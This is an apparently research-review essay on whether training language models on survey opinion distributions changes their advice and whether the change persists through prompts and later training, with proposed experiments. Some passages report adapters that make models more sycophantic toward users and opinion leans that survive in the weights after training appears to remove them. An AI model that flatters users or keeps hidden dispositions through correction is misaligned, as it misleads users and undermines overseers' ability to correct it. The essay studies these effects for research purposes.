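Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, did this with personas. They gave questionnaires to eight open models. They also took 104 real queries from users and advice columns, each with five ready-made replies that expressed known values, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. A model's ranking of the ten values on a questionnaire correlated at about 0.3 with the ranking implied by its reply probabilities, while two versions of the questionnaire correlated with each other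 at 0.74.

They then added personas to the prompts. Telling a model it was a person of a particular background changed its questionnaire answers much as real people's answers differ by background, but it didn't produce the corresponding changes in the reply probabilities. Kocielnik and colleagues' persona prompts also made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those descriptions.

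Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the wording of questionnaire items makes the value being measured explicit, so a model can recognise what is being asked and answer accordingly. When they reworded the items to make the value less obvious, models answered questions about the same value less consistently. A request for advice about a difficult sister contains far fewer cues of this kind. If survey training teaches a model to respond to those cues, its survey answers could change completely while its advice stays the same.

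Still, a persona is a temporary instruction, while training changes or adds to the weights used for every prompt. The models that Kang and colleagues trained on written arguments and ratings gave different opinions on new questions, and the risk-seeking models of Bozoukov and colleagues described themselves differently. So training in one format can change a model's answers in others. None of these studies shows how much training on option letters does this.

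### How to test advice directly

No published study appears to have measured the stance of a model's essays or advice before and after opinion-distribution training. Jo's prompts come closest, but they have no measure of stance. The written percentages in *MindVote* are predictions about other people. Such a study would be feasible with existing data and models.

Researchers could start with an instruction-tuned model of at least seven or eight billion parameters and train three adapters for it. The first would learn the public's answer distributions as option letters. The second would learn the same answers written out as sentences, to check that the test can detect a change in the model's writing when training causes one. If neither adapter changed the model's advice, the test might be too insensitive. If only the second did, the first probably had no effect because it was trained on letters.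 The third adapter would again use shuffled human answers as a control.

The prompts should look like ordinary requests and avoid the survey's wording. For the education-spending question, a town councillor could ask how to divide a $1 million surplus between schools, road repairs and a tax refund. The amount recommended for schools is a number, so nobody has to interpret the reply. An undecided voter could ask how to vote on a death penalty ballot measure. Requests that force a recommendation are better than asking what the model thinks, which can produce a balanced essay that reveals little about which side the model favours. Each issue should also have a version that names a group, such as a request to write to a newspaper as a retired farmer, to separate the model's knowledge of groups from its own recommendations.

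Most replies would need a stance label. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) offers a good method. It sorts free-text answers on political topics into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated, and checks the classifier against 264 answers labelled by two people. The neutral label matters because, as with CultureLLM, training could make a model more willing to take sides without changing which side it takes. Rakshit and colleagues' results give an idea of the accuracy to expect. Their two human annotators agreed on stance with a kappa of 0.81, while the automatic judge agreed with people at about 0.62.

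Human labels are particularly important because models used as judges may share the errors of the models they rate. On one of the traits that Contreras measured, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with other models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Comparing the arguments in the replies would also help. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) collected 156,000 answers to the Political Compass test from six models and found that their written justifications were more alike than their verdicts. Training might likewise change a model's conclusions but leave its reasons mostly the same.

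The sample should contain many issues and only a moderate number of replies to each. For every issue, researchers would measure how far the adapter moved the advice in the direction in which it had moved the option letters, and then average over the issues. With $m$ issues and $n$ replies per issue from each version of the model, the standard error is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

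where $p$ is the share of replies on one side and $\tau$ is how much the true effect varies between issues. Suppose that $p$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 10 percentage points. With 50 issues and 100 replies to each, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 4.9 points. With 200 issues and 25 replies to each, which takes the same 5,000 replies per version, it could detect a shift of 3.4 points. OpinionQA is large enough for this, because the 15% of questions that Jo kept for testing come to about 225.

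Labelling errors would make the test less sensitive. If the judge mislabelled one in ten of the replies on each side, a true shift of 5 points would be measured as 4. Researchers should therefore report the judge's error rate with the result, particularly if they find no change.

A cheaper first step would use Song and colleagues' ready-made replies. For a situation $s$ and a reply $r$, researchers would calculate the change in log-probability when they switch the adapter on:

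$$\Delta(r) = \log P_{\text{on}}(r \mid s) - \log P_{\text{off}}(r \mid s)$$

Researchers would then check whether replies that express the values favoured by the training data gain more in score than other replies to the same query. Differences in length and style make it hard to compare replies within a single model, but subtracting each reply's adapter-off score removes much of their effect. This test needs no judge or newly written text, and researchers could run it on any survey-trained open model. It could miss changes that appear only in the model's own writing, such as staying neutral less often, so it would help researchers decide whether the larger experiment is worthwhile but would not replace it.

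## Whether the change survives unrelated prompts and further training

Someone who thinks education should come first will still think so after talking about football for an hour, and probably after taking an accounting course. A model might give the trained answers right after training, however the questions are worded or formatted, but lose them as soon as a user changes the subject or a developer trains it on something else.

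The effect of training on survey answers could persist in three ways. The model might still give the trained answers when the survey question follows, for example, a page of unrelated text, another persona or a long conversation. It might still give them after a developer fine-tunes it on unrelated data, such as maths problems. If that fine-tuning weakens the trained answers, the model might relearn them from a few survey examples faster than a model with no survey training would learn them.

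If opinion-distribution training only corrects answer frequencies, the correction should hold regardless of the preceding text, as long as the model still answers with an option letter. Later training that makes the model more confident in its answers would undo the correction. If the model has learned what groups think, a new persona should change its answers, because it learned to follow the prompt's description of a person. Its knowledge should mostly survive later training, since much of it predates the survey data. If the model's own values have changed, it should play the persona and return to its new answers once the user drops the persona. If later training weakens this change, the effects on its advice and survey answers should fade together.

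Quick relearning is compatible with all three views, so telling them apart depends on which behaviors return. Retraining on a few tax questions might restore only the right amount of spread in the model's answers, or it might also restore the differences between named groups or the model's advice about schools.

A change can fade with further training even if it wasn't superficial. People lose sincere convictions after changing jobs or countries, and enough contrary training can remove a disposition that a model showed in everything it wrote. Persistence doesn't show that a model holds a value either, since a habit of picking the second option could last just as long.

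### Prompts that push the other way

Suh et al., Cao et al. and Jo tested distribution-trained models on new questions, groups, surveys or topics. These tests provide little evidence about whether the change survives unrelated prompts or further training. In *MindVote*, models with SubPOP adapters did worse as the background text grew longer, but a base model without an adapter might have done the same.

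Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closest to a direct test. They took 200 OpinionQA questions on which the most common answers of Democrats and Republicans fall on opposite sides of the scale. They trained on half of the questions, with 25 rewordings of each. A chosen share of the training examples had the Democratic answer, and the rest had the Republican one. The prompts did not name any group.

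This method discards the distribution of answers within each party. But a model trained on 60% Democratic answers should learn to give those answers a probability of about 0.6, as in other supervised training on single answers. The method is therefore a reasonable stand-in for training on a divided public.

Liu and colleagues score a model by how often its top answer matches each party's, and report that training amplifies the mix. A 60% Democratic mix produced a Llama model with a Democratic score of 72%. However, if a model learned the 60/40 split perfectly, its top answer would always be the Democratic one and it would score 100%, so a score above 60% doesn't necessarily mean that training amplified the mix.

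They then tried to change the answers. In some prompts they cited the other party's answer, for instance as what most people or most researchers say. In others they told the model to ignore the question and output that answer's number. The table shows the share of answers that switched to the other party's, for versions of Llama-3.1-8B with two rounds of training. The last two columns show changes to the model's weights.

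| Lean after first round, then after second | Prompt cites other answer | Prompt orders other answer | 40 contrary training examples | Second update halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 21% | 58% | 27% | 7% |
| Republican, Republican | 0% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Democratic, Democratic | 2% | 14% | 26% | 1% |
| Republican, Democratic | 1% | 2% | 37% | 59% |
| Democratic, Republican | 2% | 6% | 35% | 48% |

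The neutral models, which were trained on evenly divided answers, were the easiest to shift with prompts, while changing the weights had more effect on models that had switched parties. The prompts must have worked on neutral models partly because many of their answers were close to a tie. That can't be the only reason, because models that started neutral and then became Democratic still complied with the order 39% of the time, compared with 14% for models that had been Democratic throughout. The neutral results also come from only three models.

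The low figures don't show that the models held firm opinions, since an assistant that follows instructions should output the number it is told to, whatever its opinions. These were base models with almost no practice at following instructions, and before training Llama had picked the same option number for every question. They may have ignored the extra text, like Centaur, which kept predicting human choices when told to answer J.

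When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training mostly reversed too. Much of what persisted under the contrary prompts was therefore a tendency to answer a particular question with a particular number. All the prompts were related to the question, so the effect of an ordinary conversation on these models remains unknown.

### What a second round of training erases

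Liu and colleagues also trained eleven Llama models whose Democratic scores ranged from 0 to 99%, then trained each one again on the same questions with a new mix of answers. A second round of supervised training on a roughly even mix made every model neutral, but direct preference optimisation on an even mix left the models close to their starting scores.

This looks like a difference in how firmly the models held their leanings, but it follows from the objectives. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of the Democratic answer over the Republican one, and $p$ the share of Democratic answers in the new data. A fully trained model would end up at

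$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \ \text{ (supervised)}, \qquad \ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} \ \text{ (preference)}$$

The supervised training loss doesn't include the old model's answers, so balanced data move a model that gives the Republican answer 99% of the time to 50%. Preference training measures every change relative to the old model, scaled by a setting $\beta$ (0.1 here), so balanced data leave the model at 99%. The same lean can therefore look superficial or persistent, depending on how a developer trains the model next. The preference training also used a learning rate 40 times smaller, which may have added to the difference.

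Reinforcement learning can also preserve a lean when a model's answers don't vary. Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation, which samples eight answers and rewards the better ones relative to the rest. If all eight are the same, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. When Liu and colleagues applied this method after preference training, four of the eleven Llama models did not become neutral under any mix.

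Further training changed the spread of the answers more than their average lean. Liu and colleagues measure confidence on a scale from 0 (equal probability for every option) to 1 (certainty). After supervised training on evenly divided answers, confidence averaged less than 0.25. Adding preference training on equally divided data raised it to about 0.7, and adding reinforcement learning after that raised it above 0.9. The models still favoured neither party overall, but they had become nearly certain in their answers to individual questions.

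The formula may explain this. If the labels were assigned at random, a question with 25 examples could easily get 14 Democratic answers and 11 Republican ones. Preference training multiplies the log-odds of that 56% by ten, which moves a model from even odds to a 92% chance of giving the Democratic answer. This is a serious loss for a model that should match an opinion distribution, even though the average lean hasn't changed.

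The 40 contrary examples, taken from questions outside the test, provide some evidence about relearning. For a model that had switched parties, they favored its original side. Among models that preference training had turned from Republican to Democratic, 63% of the Democratic answers switched back, while 34% switched among models that were Democratic before and after preference training. When the second round of training was supervised, the figures were 21% and 12%.

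Some of the old lean had evidently survived the training that reversed it, and more of it survived preference training. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the models whose lean was reversed may have ended with a weaker one. Every round of training also used opinion questions. Liu and colleagues mixed in up to five general-knowledge questions for each opinion question, and the models still learned the lean. But learning a lean alongside general-knowledge questions is easier than keeping it through later training on those questions alone.

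### What assistant training does to spread and stance

A company might train a model on opinion distributions first and then train it to be an assistant. Ziaei followed one family of models through the stages of assistant training, but those models had no survey training beforehand, so the study is only indirect evidence about whether the effects of survey training would last.

The Llama 3.1 70B base model gave answers with 1.22 times the human spread. The first stage of assistant training, supervised instruction tuning, produced Tulu 3 and cut the ratio to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. Preference training raised the ratio to 0.64, and a final stage of reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.60. The base model's ratio was about the same for five Western countries and seven others, but instruction tuning reduced it to 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

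If the same happened to a distribution-trained model, instruction tuning would remove much of the spread it had learned from the survey data, and more for Nigeria than for Germany. This comparison calls for caution because the base model received the questions as plain text while the others received them as a chat, and all the figures use each model's most probable answer. The base model's answers were also too varied to begin with, so some narrowing was an improvement.

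Stances in written replies seem to change at the same stage. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, on 11 topics at regular points during training. GPT-4o classified five replies to each question as support, neutral or oppose. The researchers measured how far the average probability of each stance moved, and how early in training it neared its highest or lowest value.

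Supervised training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers that a three-billion-parameter Llama model gave on immigration by 0.38. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15. The data leaned the same way, with 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach opinions.

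Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training rarely changes these stances, because the preferred and rejected replies in the usual datasets differ more in style than in opinion. This is a little too strong, since one preference method raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than two-thirds of the largest change just described. When the researchers built pairs of replies that took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation raised support on immigration by as much as 0.53. Proximal policy optimisation, which penalises departures from the earlier model, hardly changed it.

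For an assistant, the order of training probably matters a good deal. If survey training comes before instruction tuning, the tuning could erase both the spread of answers and any effect on written opinions. Survey training has a better chance of lasting if it comes after instruction tuning and is followed only by ordinary preference data. Running the same stages in a different order would be enough to test this.

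### Training on unrelated data

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, fine-tuned mT5, a small multilingual model, on text unrelated to surveys. The model then completed 237 statements based on the World Values Survey by choosing between two words, such as "important" and "unimportant". Fine-tuning on only 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia or news articles changed 7 to 35% of its choices, depending on the languages and the source. Bible and Quran text changed 9 to 43%.

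Religious text had a somewhat larger effect, but the content of the text can't explain most of these changes. Among the news sources, Reuters articles, which the researchers had chosen as politically neutral, tended to change the most answers. In any one test language, the model tended to change its answers to the same statements whatever language the new text was in, probably because it had no firm answers to them to begin with. The model is far smaller and older than current assistants, but the result still means that researchers can't attribute every change in a survey-trained model's answers to the fading of its survey training.

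Unrelated training can have an effect similar to that of opinion-distribution training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) compares a model's answers to nine political questions before and after training on sports preferences. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The two fine-tuned versions, one southern and one coastal, gave much wider distributions that were similar to each other, though neither was fine-tuned on polls. Some of the added variety was noise, because the coastal version also gave incoherent explanations, including one about taco ingredients.

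Training data that look harmless can change how a model behaves in other contexts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained only on examples appropriate in their own context, then tested in a context where the same behaviour was wrong. On gender equality, the rate of bad answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. A persistence test therefore needs later training data that researchers have checked for indirect effects on the opinions being tested, and a comparison model that receives the same later training.

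The drift may be back toward pre-trained behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to return to that behaviour when fine-tuned further, a tendency they call elasticity. Performance on the aligned behaviour fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pre-trained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data. They explain it by treating training as compression. A model compresses all its training data together, and because the fine-tuning data are a tiny part of the total, further fine-tuning worsens their compression far more than that of the pre-training data.

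*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples. It argues that examples furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do the most to return the model to its behaviour before alignment. Both studies concern safety and similar behaviour, so applying their findings to survey answers is a guess.

If elasticity does apply, measuring only distances can be misleading. In Suh and colleagues' OpinionQA results, survey training reduced the Llama-2 chat model's distance from human answers from 0.308 to 0.109. The base model, which had neither chat nor survey training, was at 0.173. A survey-trained chat model that drifted all the way back to its pre-trained behaviour would therefore end up near 0.173. About two-thirds of the improvement would appear to have survived, even though the model had lost everything it learned from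 the survey data.

### A change that can be switched off

Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly. This shows where the change is stored, but not that the change is superficial, because anyone with a copy of the original weights can undo full fine-tuning just as completely. Liu and colleagues trained one model both with LoRA and, separately, with full fine-tuning. They got the same overall pattern, though full fine-tuning had somewhat stronger effects on average.

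An adapter can affect everything the model does while it is on. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained a separate adapter for each of 13 American groups, such as Republicans or people with low incomes. They trained on written replies that argued for the group's most common answer, not on the group's distribution of answers. They then tested the models without mentioning any group.

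On new questions where the groups disagreed, the preference-trained adapters favoured their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0%. Without an adapter, both figures were 29.1%. So the adapters moved the models' default stance toward the right group.

The adapters also affected tasks unrelated to the polls. Zhao and colleagues gave the models 200 posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and about 2,000 factual questions that tested whether a model would give in to a user's mistaken belief or doubts. The adapters changed how readily the models flattered or gave way to users, and the changes differed by group. Some measures rose while others fell, so an average would have hidden much of the effect. Adapters for comparable groups were trained on the same questions and the same number of examples, so the extra training alone can't easily explain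 the differences between them, though chance differences between training runs might.

Liu and colleagues found a weaker effect of this kind. They had models with opposite leanings answer common-sense, general-knowledge and maths questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models leaned slightly the same way as their teachers. On the opinion questions their teachers had trained on, the gap between opposite leanings averaged 1.5 to 5.6 points, compared with 62.8 for the teachers. The answers to unrelated tasks must have carried a very small trace of the opinion training.

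### Evidence from inside the model

Measurements inside the network might show whether an opinion that has disappeared from a model's answers is gone or only suppressed, which the model's behaviour can't show. Mazeika and colleagues could predict models' preferences from their internal activity, and Huang, Li and Shao got most of the benefit of survey training by updating only the last block and the output layer. Neither result shows what happens to the change after training.

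Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the network that corresponds to party. They averaged a middle layer's activity for Democratic answers, subtracted the average for Republican answers, and added the difference to the model's activity while it answered different questions. This switched 30% of answers to the other party's in models that had been neutral throughout, compared with 6 to 8% in models that had leaned one way throughout. A direction taken from one set of questions could therefore influence answers to another set, which would be surprising if the model had stored each answer separately. But the added activity was half as large as the model's typical activity at that point, and a change that large might alter many answers whatever its direction. Repeating the test with random directions of the same size would show how much of the effect depended on party.

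The weights provide clearer evidence of a hidden lean. Liu and colleagues took a Republican model that preference training had turned Democratic and kept only half of that last update. This returned 94% of the model's Democratic answers to the Republican side, compared with 38% when the second round of training had been supervised. The earlier lean was still in the weights, and the later training had mostly outweighed it.

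The same approach would help with distribution-trained models. Researchers could record the average change an adapter makes to the model's activity, then look for it after further training on unrelated data. If the model's answers had reverted, but strengthening the recorded change restored the survey-trained answers more easily than it produced them in a model with no survey training, the later training had suppressed the change without erasing it. Researchers could also look for the change while the model gives advice about a school budget. Even a clear match could represent what Americans say about schools rather than what the model favours, so they would have to alter the matching activity and see whether the recommendation changed.

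### Measuring persistence against a control

A good test would start with three copies of one instruction-tuned model. One would learn real opinion distributions, another would learn the same distributions shuffled among the questions, and the third would get no survey training. Researchers would merge any adapters into the weights, because later training can't overwrite an adapter that stays separate and fixed. All three copies would then train on the same unrelated data, such as maths problems and code.

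The researchers would measure all the copies before this training and again after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. With $W$ for the distance from human answers after $t$ examples, the share of the improvement that remains is

$$R(t) = \frac{W_{\text{none}}(t) - W_{\text{survey}}(t)}{W_{\text{none}}(0) - W_{\text{survey}}(0)}$$

Suppose the distances are 0.30 without survey training and 0.11 with it, and that later training changes them to 0.24 and 0.16. $R$ is then 0.42. Without the control, 74% of the improvement would seem to have survived, because the later training also improved the model without survey training.

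The same formula works for prompts, with the preceding text in place of $t$. Researchers would ask each question with no preceding text, after a short unrelated passage, after a very long one, and after a conversation about something like cooking. A model asked to role-play a farmer should answer as one, so for personas the important measurement comes after the user has ended the role-play. Every measurement should include requests for advice as well as survey questions, to see whether the change fades from both together.

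To test relearning, researchers would retrain all three copies on small numbers of real survey examples and count how many each copy needs to reach a set distance on questions left out of the retraining. If the copy trained on shuffled answers recovered as fast as the one trained on real answers, the survey training would have left only familiarity with the format and the usual spread of answers.

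Researchers should publish their thresholds before the experiment starts. They might count the change as persisting if the whole 95% interval for $R$ lies above 0.5, as mostly faded if the whole interval lies below 0.2, and as undecided otherwise. They would also need several training runs for each copy. When Liu and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds, the typical variation in a model's party score ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and method. With a single run of each copy, a difference of five points could easily be chance.
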